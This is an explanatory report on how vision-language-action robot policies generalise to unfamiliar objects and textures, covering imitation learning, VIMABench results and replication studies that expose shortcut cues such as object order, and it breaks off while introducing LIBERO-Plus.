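# How Robot Foundation Models Handle Unfamiliar Objects and Visual Patterns, and How This Is Tested

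## What are robot foundation models, and what counts as outside their training?

A robot foundation model is a control policy trained on large, varied data and meant to serve many tasks. A policy is a function that takes the robot's observations and an instruction, and returns the robot's next actions. Robotics researchers used to train a separate policy for each robot, task and room. A foundation model is an attempt to cover many of these with one network.

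Most current robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the mug in the sink") and outputs robot actions. It is usually built on a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on images and text from the web. The term VLA dates from 2023, when Google DeepMind introduced its RT-2 model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works up to October 2026. The systems it covers range from open models that run on a consumer graphics card to proprietary ones that clean homes that were not in their training data.

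Training demonstrations can't cover every kitchen, so a household robot will encounter mugs, tablecloths and tools that nobody showed it how to handle. Generalisation is the ability to handle them. To measure it, we need to know what the robot was trained on, because an object is new only relative to the training data.

### How a policy learns from demonstrations

The training data comes mostly from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the commands. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up. The operator steers a robot arm with the controllers of a virtual-reality headset, and the system logs actions 15 times a second together with three camera streams. Software picks the next task at random from a list for that scene, so that operators don't favour the easy ones. Crowd workers later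 write up to three instructions for each recording.

Imitation learning then adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, until the demonstrated actions become probable. The quantity to minimise is a sum over all the time steps t in the demonstrations:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ; θ)

Here oₜ is the observation (camera images plus the positions of the robot's joints), ℓ is the instruction, aₜ is the action the operator took, and π(…) is the probability the policy gives that action. A demonstrated action with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training corrects the policy most strongly where it disagrees most with the operator. The formula doesn't measure whether the mug ended up in the sink. It also doesn't distinguish the mug from the tablecloth, because any image feature that helps predict the action lowers the loss.

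Many recent models achieve the same result with slightly different training. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, first learns actions as discrete symbols with a loss of this kind. Its developers then add a module trained by flow matching. This module learns to turn random noise into a smooth sequence of actions, with a squared error as the loss (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *π0.5*).

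Almost every recent policy for robot arms also predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of one action at a time. The probability in the formula becomes π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | oₜ, ℓ; θ) for a chunk of k actions. π0.5 predicts chunks of 50 actions and sends commands at 50 Hz, so each chunk spans one second. The robot carries out all or part of a chunk before switching to a new one, and new images don't affect its motion until it switches.

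Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, propose two explanations for the benefit of chunking. They trained policies on 90 simulated tasks and found that the operator's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, which is consistent with people's delayed reactions. On those tasks, a policy that output single actions from an old observation did as well as chunking. In other settings, delay explained only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to a kind of averaging, in which a chunked policy behaves like an ensemble because it learns to predict each action from observations of many ages.

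Chunking also affects the main weakness of imitation, which is that one error can lead to more. The policy is trained only on observations from demonstrations, but during execution the robot's own actions determine what it sees next. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the next image may show a view that no demonstration contains, and the next action is likely to be worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert visited can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. With ε at one in a thousand and T at 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors. This is the worst case, but some problems reach it.

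The worst case is more severe when actions are continuous, such as arm positions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that execution error can exceed training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances. The proof does not cover more complicated policies or demonstrations that are varied enough, and both exceptions correspond to practical methods. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that chunking stabilises the learned policy, and that adding noise to the expert's actions during data collection provides examples of how to recover from errors.

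Even a slightly unfamiliar object can therefore cause a serious failure. The first error may be small, such as a grasp a little too high, but the errors can grow as the robot drifts further from the situations in its training data.

### Three stages of training and two open datasets

Most VLAs are trained in three stages, although developers use different names for them. *DM0* (2026), the report on a VLA of that name, calls them pretraining, mid-training and post-training. Pretraining trains a general vision-language model on web pages, driving footage and some robot-related data. Mid-training adds action prediction, using data from many kinds of robot. Post-training narrows the data to a few target robots.

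The first stage often happens at another company. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, starts from PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter model that Google trained on web images and text. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), Physical Intelligence then trained π0 on hundreds of tasks across seven kinds of robot. The last stage, fine-tuning, uses a smaller dataset for a particular robot or set of tasks.

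The stages overlap in the data they use. Black and colleagues kept mixing web captions, question answering and object-location data into both robot stages of π0.5 to preserve what the model had learned from the web. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first robot stage came from mobile robots doing household chores, the job they built the model for.

Robot training datasets have grown quickly. RT-1, a Google model from 2022, was trained on about 130,000 demonstrations, and π0 on about 10,000 hours of data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports training on over 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, which draw on data from hand-held grippers that people operate directly. Post-training then used about 10,000 hours of data, including data from robot arms and mobile robots.

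The two open datasets that matter most here are Open X-Embodiment and DROID. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and converted them into one format. Most of the combined dataset's 527 skills are variants of picking something up and putting it down. DROID's collectors recorded new data with one type of robot arm, which they wheeled from room to room on a desk.

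| | Open X-Embodiment | DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | over 1 million at release, 1.4 million by a 2024 count | 76,000 (350 hours) |
| Robots | 22 types | one type |
| Scenes | 311 | 564, in 52 buildings |
| Distinct verbs in the instructions | 217 | 86 |

The scene and verb counts come from Khazatsky and colleagues, who apply the same rules to both datasets. Under their rules, moving the robot to another corner of the kitchen makes a new scene, but changing the tablecloth does not. A dataset with 564 scenes could therefore contain many surface patterns or few.

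DROID has about a twentieth as many demonstrations as Open X-Embodiment but nearly twice as many scenes, which may make it better for generalisation. The datasets that make up Open X-Embodiment are each narrow and overlap little. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a source of shortcuts (cues irrelevant to the task that happen to predict the right action). Open X-Embodiment became a common training set for academic models, but most industrial models, as Kadam and Parsa note, train mainly on their developers' own data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a given object was included.

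### New relative to what?

Under the textbook definition, test data are in-distribution if they come from the same probability distribution as a given training set, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that there is no generally accepted precise version of this definition. Strictly speaking, a single mug is neither, because a distribution describes a whole collection. In practice, researchers list the objects in the training set and treat any object not on the list as out-of-distribution.

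Covariate shift is particularly relevant here. In this kind of shift, the inputs change but the correct response to each input stays the same. For example, adding blue stripes to a white mug doesn't change the right way to grasp it. A policy can still fail if its action depended on something that changed. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that identifies cookware partly by the kitchen behind it, and so may not recognize a pan on a sofa.

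A VLA has several training sets, one for each stage, which makes it harder to say whether an object is outside its training. Suppose that every mug in the robot data is plain white, so the striped mug is new relative to those data. The web has many photographs of striped mugs captioned as mugs, so the underlying vision-language model has very probably learned to connect that appearance with the word. If the robot picks up the striped mug on request, it has done something that no demonstration showed, but with an object whose appearance was familiar from the first stage.

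*Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, 2026) points out that published evaluations typically define out-of-distribution relative to the robot demonstrations only. This is defensible as long as researchers state the definition. However, success on a "novel" object then has at least two possible sources, knowledge from the web and skill from the robot data, and the score alone doesn't separate them. To test whether π0.5 could handle unseen categories, Black and colleagues used a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and safety goggles. These objects are common on the web, and performance on them fell significantly when the developers left the web data out of training.

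Even within a model's robot data, "unseen" can mean absent from all of it or only from the fine-tuning set. To test π0 on unseen objects, *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the second definition, because the researchers could not audit Physical Intelligence's proprietary data. They checked which objects appeared in the fine-tuning set, a public collection called BridgeData V2, and counted any others as unseen. They also argue that someone who fine-tunes a model for their own kitchen mostly wants to know how it will handle objects outside their own dataset. That seems right for a buyer, but the definition makes for a weaker test of generalisation, since some of the "unseen" objects may well have appeared in the earlier robot training.

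### Kinds of novelty

A striped mug and a funnel are both new to a robot that has only handled white mugs, but they pose different problems. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies such cases by comparing each one with a base task, such as "put carrot on plate". A change to the base task is visual if the initial camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A change can fall into one or more of these categories, which gives seven possible combinations. The taxonomy divides these further into 22 axes.

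The table applies their three tests to the most common kinds of novelty. The base task is to put a plain white mug on a plate, on a bare table.

| Kind of novelty | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| New texture on a known shape | the same mug with blue stripes | image |
| New background | the white mug on a checked tablecloth | image |
| New instance of a known category | a much wider mug with a thick handle | image and actions |
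| New category | a funnel | image, instruction and actions |
| New affordance (a new way the object must be handled) | a mug with a lid to unscrew | actions, usually with the image and instruction |
| New combination of known parts | the white mug on a sponge, where both are familiar but never occurred together | instruction and actions, often the image |

Adding stripes to a mug is a purely visual change if the instruction is still "the mug". If the instruction changes from "the white mug" to "the striped mug", the change is also semantic. A behavioural change can be invisible, as when a mug has a lead base that doesn't alter its appearance but means it needs a firmer grip. Deciding whether a change is behavioural also requires a judgement about what an expert would do. A mug two millimetres wider probably calls for the same motion and one twice as wide does not, but the cutoff depends on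 the gripper.

The taxonomy covers single changes to short tasks, so a new mug in a new kitchen counts as two changes. Its broad division seems to reflect a real difference, because the policies Gao and colleagues tested on physical robots generally performed better under purely visual changes than under behavioural ones, except when the camera viewpoint changed.

### Recognising an object and handling it

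To put an unfamiliar object in a drawer, a robot has to find the object named in the instruction, then grip, lift and release it without dropping it. Web data can help a lot with finding the object, but they contain no motor commands, so the robot has to learn how to grip it from another source.

In simulation, Fang and colleagues separately measured whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any point, which they call intention, and whether the robot completed the task. When π0, fine-tuned on BridgeData V2, had to pick up objects absent from that dataset, it reached for the correct object in 93.8% of episodes and completed the task in 49.3%.

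The same model scored 99.0% for intention and 47.6% for success on the original tasks with familiar objects, so the results don't support attributing the gap between the two scores to unfamiliar objects to move. An unfamiliar destination, such as a keyboard in place of a plate, did lower success, to 24.4%, while intention was 100%. The intention score is lenient because the basic scenes contain only the object to move and the place to put it. With irrelevant objects added, it dropped to 82.9%.

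Black and colleagues used a stricter test of recognition for π0.5. The robot faces five objects, and the one named in the instruction is farther away than the rest, so a policy that ignores the instruction should choose correctly only about 20% of the time. They too report whether the robot chose the right object separately from whether it placed it successfully.

Chen and colleagues argue that the two abilities differ in kind. They reason that mass, friction and the way surfaces meet become apparent when something pushes on an object, which captioned photographs don't record. They conclude that a vision-language model cannot encode such properties at any scale. As worded, this is too strong. Web text includes statements that lead is heavy and wet glass is slippery, and photographs often show what an object is made of, which helps people guess its weight before lifting it. Robot demonstrations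 also record the results of contact. Their argument does support a narrower claim. When two mugs look identical but differ in weight, a model cannot tell from their appearance how hard to grip each one.

By their criterion, a robot therefore generalises physically if it still succeeds when the meaning of the task stays the same but a physical property changes in a way that requires different actions. A mug that looks the same but weighs three times as much would test this, while adding stripes to the mug would not, because the required actions stay the same.

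## How does VIMABench create unseen objects and patterns, and what do its scores show?

VIMABench is a simulated tabletop where a robot arm moves small objects according to instructions made of words and pictures. Jiang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *VIMA*, along with a policy of the same name. A script generates every demonstration, so researchers can withhold an object and be certain that no demonstration contains it. Outsiders can't do this with most industrial VLAs. But VIMA is far smaller than a VLA and was trained only on this benchmark, so its scores are better evidence of how such tests work than of what a current household robot can do.

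### How scripts build the scenes

VIMABench extends an earlier simulator, Ravens, and runs on the PyBullet physics engine. It simulates a UR5 industrial arm over a work surface of half a metre by one metre, with one camera viewing from the front and another from above. The arm uses either a suction cup to pick things up or a spatula to push them.

Each object is a three-dimensional shape covered in a texture. The shapes include blocks, bowls, pans, rings and letters, and the textures include wood, stripes and spirals. Ten shapes and ten textures would give 100 different objects, so the simulator can produce a lot of variety from short lists.

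The tasks come from 17 templates, which are instructions with gaps. The simplest is "Put {object 1} into {object 2}", where each gap holds a picture. Other templates ask the robot to rotate an object by a stated angle, match a pictured arrangement, stack objects in the order shown in a video, or sweep objects into a region without crossing a line. Some define an invented word such as "dax" with a picture and then use it in an instruction. A program fills the gaps and places the objects, producing thousands of variants of each template.

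Another script, called an oracle, produces the demonstrations. It reads the objects' positions and the correct answer directly from the simulator, so it needs no vision. Jiang and colleagues generated 50,000 demonstrations for each of 13 templates and kept the other four templates for testing. The project's code page, VIMALabs' *VIMA-Bench*, provides all 650,000 demonstrations and the simulator.

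VIMABench also withholds some shapes and textures from training. The paper has pictures of every shape and texture, but its text doesn't include how many there are or which ones were withheld. This matters for interpreting the results, because a withheld texture could be a completely new pattern or a new shade of a familiar one.

### One instruction at four levels

VIMABench has four levels of testing. Suppose the training demonstrations include a striped block going into a wooden bowl, but no pans, letters or spiral patterns.

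| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | positions only | put the striped block into the wooden bowl, with both in new places |
| 2 | combinations of shape and texture | put the wooden block into the striped bowl |
| 3 | shapes and textures | put the spiral-patterned letter into the pan |
| 4 | the task template | put all objects with the same texture as the bowl into it |

The level 4 example is one of the four templates kept for testing. A similar template used in training asks for all objects with the same outline as the container, so at test time the robot has to compare surfaces instead of shapes.

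Level 3 tests unfamiliar objects and patterns most directly, but it has two limitations. It introduces new shapes and new textures together, so the score doesn't show which of them caused trouble. The prompt also usually contains a picture of the new object, so Level 3 mainly tests visual matching. The robot can pick out a pan by finding the thing on the table that looks like the picture, without knowing what a pan is or what it is called.

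### How VIMA represents a scene

VIMA processes the camera image as a set of objects. A separate detector, Mask R-CNN, first draws a box around each one. VIMA resizes the contents of each box to 32 by 32 pixels and combines them with the box's position into one token, a list of numbers that the network processes as a unit. A typical scene produces three to eight object tokens. The pictures in the prompt go through the same process, and T5, a language model pretrained on text, encodes the resulting tokens together with the words.

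The part of the network that controls the robot then has to relate the prompt to the scene. It does this by cross-attention:

H′ = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network computes Q from the history of what the robot has observed and done, and K and V from the prompt. The number d is the length of the vectors. An entry of QKᵀ is large when an item in the history matches an item in the prompt. The softmax turns these entries into weights that add up to one, and H′ is a mixture of information from the prompt, combined using those weights. Ideally, when the spiral-patterned letter is on the table, its picture in the prompt gets a large weight. The policy could then find the letter without having encountered it before.

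The model outputs an action with two poses, one for where to pick something up and one for where to put it down. It is trained with ordinary imitation learning, using the same kind of loss as in the previous section.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues adapted three existing designs that work without an object detector. VIMA-Gato cuts the two camera images into 16 square patches and makes each patch a token. VIMA-Flamingo compresses the images into four tokens, and VIMA-GPT compresses them into one. All three receive the same prompts and demonstrations as VIMA.

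### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar objects

The table gives average success rates in per cent for the largest version of each model, which has 200 million parameters in its controller. An episode counts as a success only if the robot completes the whole task.

| Model | Level 1: new positions | Level 2: new combinations | Level 3: new objects | Level 4: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIMA | 81.5 | 81.5 | 78.7 | 48.6 |
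| VIMA-Gato | 58.0 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 16.8 |
| VIMA-Flamingo | 47.4 | 46.0 | 40.7 | 12.1 |
| VIMA-GPT | 46.9 | 46.9 | 42.2 | 12.1 |

On the 12 templates that the levels share, unfamiliar objects lower VIMA's score from 80.6% to 78.7% and VIMA-Gato's from 55.5% to about 46%. The overall averages fall further, by under three points for VIMA and 12 for VIMA-Gato, because level 3 leaves out one of the sweeping templates, on which both models do well.

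VIMA's remaining two-point drop comes mostly from one template, not from a general difficulty with unfamiliar objects. In this template, the robot puts an object into a container and then adds the object that was originally next to it. Success fell from 76.5% to 46.0%, while most other templates barely changed. The smaller VIMA models scored between 39% and 49% on this template at both levels, so the unusual result is the largest model's high score at level 1.

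VIMA's scores don't follow the order of the levels, although Jiang and colleagues call each level strictly harder than the one before. That order reflects the intended distance from the training data. The VIMA model with 92 million parameters scored 79.3% on level 1 and 81.9% on level 3, and five of the seven model sizes did better on level 3 than on level 1. Most of the 92-million model's rise comes from a template in which the robot moves an object and then returns it to its original container. On that template, level 3 success was 29.5% for the 20-million model, 84.0% for the 43-million model and 43.5% for the largest. Because results on one template vary this much between model sizes, a difference of two or three points between levels is not informative.

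The scores for "Put {object 1} into {object 2}" are easier to interpret. VIMA succeeded in 100%, 100% and 99% of episodes on the first three levels, while VIMA-Gato succeeded in 79%, 56.5% and 51%. The standard scene for this template contains the correct object, the container and one irrelevant object, so a policy that had learned only to put some loose object into the container would succeed about half the time. On level 3, all three models without a detector scored between 49% and 52%, so they may have been guessing which object to move.

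The level 4 average of 48.6% is also misleading, because VIMA did very well on two of the new templates and failed completely on the other two. It scored 100% on combining invented nouns with invented adjectives, which had appeared separately in training, and 94.5% on gathering objects by texture. It scored zero on copying a motion from video frames and on sweeping objects without touching a line.

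VIMA handled new objects much better with more training data. With 1% of the demonstrations, or about 500 per template, the 92-million-parameter model scored 36.3% on level 1 but only 15.4% on level 3. With 10%, or about 5,000 per template, it scored 76.3% and 73.2%. Within the benchmark's limited set of shapes and textures, that was enough data to close most of the gap between the two levels.

Pretraining VIMA-Gato's image encoder on other images clearly helped with new objects only when the number of demonstrations was intermediate. With 10% of the demonstrations, pretraining raised the level 3 score from 22.6% to 34.8%. With 1%, it made almost no difference (10.2% against 10.1%). With all the demonstrations, the pretrained version scored 40.9%, against 45.6% for a version whose encoder was trained from scratch.

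### What the detector and the ready-made actions leave out

VIMA receives a lot of help with vision, because Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned its object detector on 22,741 images from the benchmark's training scenes. On level 3, the detector still has to find shapes that are new to it, but on a familiar kind of table and from familiar camera positions. When they replaced the detector with perfect bounding boxes from the simulator, VIMA's scores improved only slightly. They acknowledge that the detector could struggle with hidden objects or with shapes very different from its training data.

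VIMA and VIMA-Gato also differ in how much image detail they receive. VIMA-Gato receives each camera view at 64 by 128 pixels, while VIMA gets a separate 32-by-32 image of every object. A pattern on a small block may be clear in VIMA's crop and nearly invisible in VIMA-Gato's patch. Some of VIMA's advantage on new textures could come from this difference in detail rather than from processing objects as units.

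Actions in VIMABench are simpler than those of most real robots. The policy chooses where to pick and place, and a built-in routine moves the arm. A suction cup has no fingers to position around a handle, so a new shape rarely requires a very different action. In Gao and colleagues' taxonomy, the change is mostly visual and hardly behavioural.

Episodes are also short, so errors have little chance to accumulate. In the training data, "Put {object 1} into {object 2}" takes one or two actions, and no template takes more than eight.

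Level 3 therefore tests only whether a robot can match a picture in the prompt to an object on the table. It doesn't test whether the robot can grasp an unfamiliar object, judge its weight, or recognise it in a different room or under different light. A high score is evidence of matching ability only if the policy actually compares the picture with the object.

### Reproducing the scores

Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*. They first ran the trained VIMA model that Jiang and colleagues had released. It scored 66.3%, 65.8%, 62.9% and 21.6% on the four levels, well below the published figures. They couldn't resolve the difference after several weeks of work, which included consulting the original researchers.

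Parekh and colleagues suggest three possible causes: random variation, a released model that differs from the one in the paper, or a mistake in their own reimplementation. Random variation can't be the main cause, because the success rate at gathering objects of the same shape was 5%, compared with 97% in the paper, and each figure appears to be based on 200 episodes.

They then trained new models with the original architecture code. The new version of VIMA scored 79.3%, 78.8%, 72.3% and 48.6% on levels 1 to 4. Unlike the released model, which fell short of the published scores, it came close to them on every level except level 3. Most of the level 3 drop again comes from the template about returning an object to its original container.

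They also trained three other designs to separate the effect of object tokens from that of cross-attention. The alternative to cross-attention is concatenation, which joins the prompt and the history into one long sequence.

| Design | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, cross-attention | 79.3 | 72.3 |
| Object tokens, concatenation | 79.2 | 77.1 |
| Image patches, cross-attention | 63.0 | 44.9 |
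| Image patches, concatenation | 68.0 | 52.9 |

The way the prompt enters the network matters much less than the form of the visual input. New objects appear to lower scores by two to seven points when the policy receives object tokens, and they lower scores by 15 to 18 points when it receives image patches. However, the object tokens contain a clue to the answer, so this difference is weaker evidence for giving a policy objects instead of patches than it seems.

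### Instructions without meaning

For the next tests, Parekh and colleagues used models that they had trained on paraphrased instructions. They altered the prompt at test time and allowed up to ten actions per episode. These are the average success rates for the model with object tokens and cross-attention, the design closest to VIMA:

| Prompt at test time | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 82.7 | 77.4 |
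| Words replaced by random letters, pictures kept | 50.8 | 39.9 |
| Words masked, pictures kept | 36.3 | 19.1 |
| Pictures masked, words kept | 63.6 | 56.4 |
| Everything masked | 52.4 | 40.6 |

Jiang and colleagues had earlier run a milder version of this test. They swapped words in the prompt at random, which they note could change its meaning altogether. VIMA's score fell only from 81.5% to 78.2% on level 1 and from 78.7% to 73.8% on level 3. They described this as robustness and credited T5, the pretrained language model. Parekh and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their own results. They argue that a policy should tolerate a paraphrase but fail when the instruction is nonsense, and that if it still succeeds on nonsense, it is probably relying on incidental cues.

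The pictures complicate both interpretations. If random letters surround a picture of a striped block and then a picture of a bowl, a person would probably guess that the block goes into the bowl. The model did this in 95% of level 1 episodes, which isn't obviously a flaw. In the rotation task, where only the words give the angle, success fell from 99.5% to 9.5%. The model therefore does use words for some tasks, and the 50.8% average combines tasks that need the words with tasks that don't.

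Some of the loss is also unrelated to meaning. T5 splits random letters into many small pieces, so the average prompt grew from about 20 tokens to 50. When Parekh and colleagues used equally meaningless random vocabulary items and kept the length the same, success at matching a pictured arrangement was 73.5%, compared with 17.0% for random letters.

Parekh and colleagues compare their results with a chance level of 0.125%, but this is not a useful baseline. An action consists of 14 coordinates, twelve with 50 possible values each and two with 100. They add these numbers to get 800 and take one in 800 as the chance of a correct action. If the coordinates are independent, as they assume, the numbers should be multiplied, which gives 50¹² × 100², or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ combinations. Neither calculation gives a realistic chance level, because a policy that has learned to pick things up doesn't choose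 coordinates at random, and many nearby positions would work equally well. For "Put {object 1} into {object 2}", the relevant baseline is about 50%, the chance of choosing the correct one of two loose objects.

Repeated attempts raise the scores further. Without any instruction, the model with object tokens and concatenation completed this task in 12.5% of level 1 episodes when it had to avoid mistakes, but in 73.0% when it could keep trying. In one episode with a nonsense instruction, a model kept putting objects into the container until the episode ended in success.

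### The order of the objects gives away the answer

The results with everything masked are harder to explain. In "Put {object 1} into {object 2}", a blank prompt does not indicate which object to move, so even a policy that makes no mistakes should succeed at most about half the time. The model with object tokens and cross-attention succeeded in 99% of episodes on level 1 and 96% on level 3, so it must have got the information from somewhere other than the prompt.

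Parekh and colleagues identified the order of the object tokens as a likely source. In their set-up, the simulator lists the container first, then the object to move, then any irrelevant objects. A policy can therefore learn to move the second item into the first without using the prompt or the patterns on the objects. This shortcut works equally well with familiar and unfamiliar objects.

When they shuffled the tokens, the model's average fell from 82.7% to 40.9% on level 1 and from 77.4% to 33.3% on level 3, even with the instruction intact. A model trained on a fixed order might fail only because a shuffled list is unfamiliar, so they also trained models on shuffled lists. Those with cross-attention scored 59.7% on level 1, 42.1% on level 2 and 38.1% on level 3, so scores were no longer nearly equal across these levels.

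The effect was even larger on "Put {object 1} into {object 2}". The concatenation model trained on shuffled lists succeeded in 96.0% of episodes with familiar objects, 35.5% with new combinations and 37.0% with new objects. It had evidently learned to use the pictures in the prompt, but mainly for combinations of shape and texture seen in training.

The shuffling changes the order at every step, which makes objects harder to track during a long task and could explain some of the drop in the averages. But this is a weak explanation for a task that takes one or two actions, and it doesn't explain why new combinations are so much harder than familiar ones.

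When Parekh and colleagues replaced the pictures in the prompt with verbal descriptions, the cross-attention model still put new objects into the correct container 99% of the time. But the same model scored 97% on this task with no prompt at all, so this result is not good evidence that it had learned to connect images with language, which is how they interpret results like this.

It is less clear how much the problem affects the original VIMA scores. Parekh and colleagues used perfect object outlines from the simulator, while Jiang and colleagues' main results rely on Mask R-CNN, which may not list objects in the same order. The original scores may therefore be more reliable than those of the retrained models. Still, T5 can't explain success when the prompt has no words to encode, so its quality does not fully explain why VIMA-like models succeed with damaged prompts.

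The models with image patches offer a cleaner test of unfamiliar objects, because they receive no list. The table gives their success at "Put {object 1} into {object 2}" without any mistakes, in per cent:

| Model and objects | With the prompt | Without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, familiar objects (level 1) | 88.5 | 52.0 |
| Cross-attention, new objects (level 3) | 61.0 | 37.5 |
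| Concatenation, familiar objects (level 1) | 94.0 | 56.5 |
| Concatenation, new objects (level 3) | 57.5 | 52.0 |

Without a prompt, these models do about as well as guessing, or worse, so the difference between the columns roughly measures how much they gain from the pictures and words. Both gain about 37 points with familiar objects, but with new objects the cross-attention model gains 23.5 and the concatenation model only 5.5. These small networks had serious difficulty matching a picture to an unfamiliar object, which was not apparent from the high scores of the object-token models.

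### More clutter and unusual containers

Parekh and colleagues also made the scenes harder in ways a competent robot should be able to handle. One version increases the number of irrelevant objects, from one to six in the task "Put {object 1} into {object 2}". Another replaces the usual containers with shapes that appeared in training only as objects to move, so the robot might have to put a block onto a letter.

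The two models with object tokens have almost the same average scores in ordinary scenes, but they fail these tests in different ways. The next table shows how often each model completed the same task on level 3 without any mistakes, again in per cent.

| Test | Cross-attention | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| Six irrelevant objects | 59.0 | 95.0 |
| Unusual container | 100.0 | 30.5 |
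| No prompt | 96.0 | 10.0 |
| Shuffled object tokens | 14.5 | 17.0 |

The cross-attention model seems to rely almost entirely on the order of the list. An unusual container or a blank prompt has little effect on it, but it performs poorly when the list is longer. The concatenation model needs both the prompt and the order, and it depends on the container having a familiar shape. An ordinary level 3 score would not have revealed these dependencies.

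Clutter also severely hurt the models that use image patches. With six irrelevant objects, the cross-attention version fell from 61% to 11% on this task with new objects. Jiang and colleagues added only one extra object in their own test, and VIMA's level 3 average fell from 78.7% to 72.9%, which they considered a minimal loss. The test with six is more relevant to a household robot, because a kitchen counter usually holds more than four things.

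Across all templates, clutter and unusual conditions together reduced the score of the cross-attention model with object tokens from 67.9% to 33.0% on level 3. The model scored about the same on level 1 under the same conditions (30.2%), so unfamiliar objects did not cause the drop. The number of objects and their roles in the task mattered more than whether the model had seen them before.

### Later results on the benchmark

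Researchers have since tried policies built on general vision-language models. Wizwand's *Robot Manipulation Generalization on VIMA-Bench* (2026) publicly lists scores for LLaRA, which fine-tunes such a model on robot demonstrations, and for a version of LLaRA with an add-on called IVRA. The table gives average success rates in per cent, and "supplied" means that the policy received perfect object detections.

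| Policy | Object detections | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIMA | supplied | 80.7 | 81.9 | 77.9 | 48.8 |
| LLaRA | supplied | 90.0 | 88.1 | 79.2 | 33.8 |
| LLaRA with IVRA | supplied | 90.4 | 88.5 | 80.8 | 37.5 |
| LLaRA, 12% of the data | none | 69.6 | 66.5 | 57.1 | 22.5 |
| LLaRA with IVRA, 12% of the data | none | 73.1 | 70.4 | 61.3 | 27.5 |

Starting from a model with broad knowledge of images and language, as LLaRA does, helped most with familiar objects. When given object detections, LLaRA beats VIMA by more than nine points on level 1 but by only about one on level 3, and it does much worse on new tasks. From level 1 to level 3, LLaRA's score drops by about 11 points, while VIMA's drops by three.

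Without supplied detections, LLaRA scores at least 20 points lower on the first three levels. Part of the difference may come from the smaller training set, so the list doesn't show how much the detections contribute. The scores with supplied detections also need to be checked for a drop when the objects are given in random order, which Wizwand doesn't report.

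## What happens in newer simulators when objects, textures and scenes change?

In newer simulators, unlike in VIMABench, the policy controls the arm's motion and usually has to position a two-fingered gripper. Researchers can therefore use these simulators to test full-size VLAs. LIBERO, one of the most popular, barely tests unfamiliar objects, so several later benchmarks modify or replace it to test them.

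### What a high LIBERO score measures

In LIBERO, which Bo Liu and colleagues released in 2023, a simulated robot arm does household tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIBERO has 130 tasks and 67 objects. Published scores usually cover 40 of the tasks, in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

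Many VLAs now score above 95% on these suites. But *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) points out that LIBERO trains and tests policies in nearly identical environments. At test time, the robot faces the same objects in the same scene, with small differences in their starting positions.

A policy can reach such scores without pretraining. *EBench* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 94.1% for π0 and 95.7% for a model of similar design that wasn't pretrained. The two models use different vision-language backbones, so the comparison is rough. On the paper's own benchmark, pretraining raised π0.5's score from 15.9% to 41.0%. Pretraining is where a policy could learn about objects that aren't in the demonstrations, so a test on which pretraining makes no visible difference probably doesn't measure that knowledge.

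In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a blank instruction to OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that scores about 97% on LIBERO. Its success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the robot usually still picked up the original object. The policy could evidently choose an action from the scene alone.

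COLOSSEUM, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to measure what happens when the test scene differs from training. It had 20 tasks for a single arm and changed features such as the lighting, background and camera position, mostly one at a time. Its slow simulator limited the number of test episodes, and the benchmark didn't test changes in instruction wording.

### Changes to appearance and layout

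Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus by changing seven factors in LIBERO's 40 test tasks. They generated 14,000 variants, removed those that all or most of their test models solved, and kept 10,030. For the models below, this filtering raised or lowered scores by less than ten points, so it doesn't explain the large drops.

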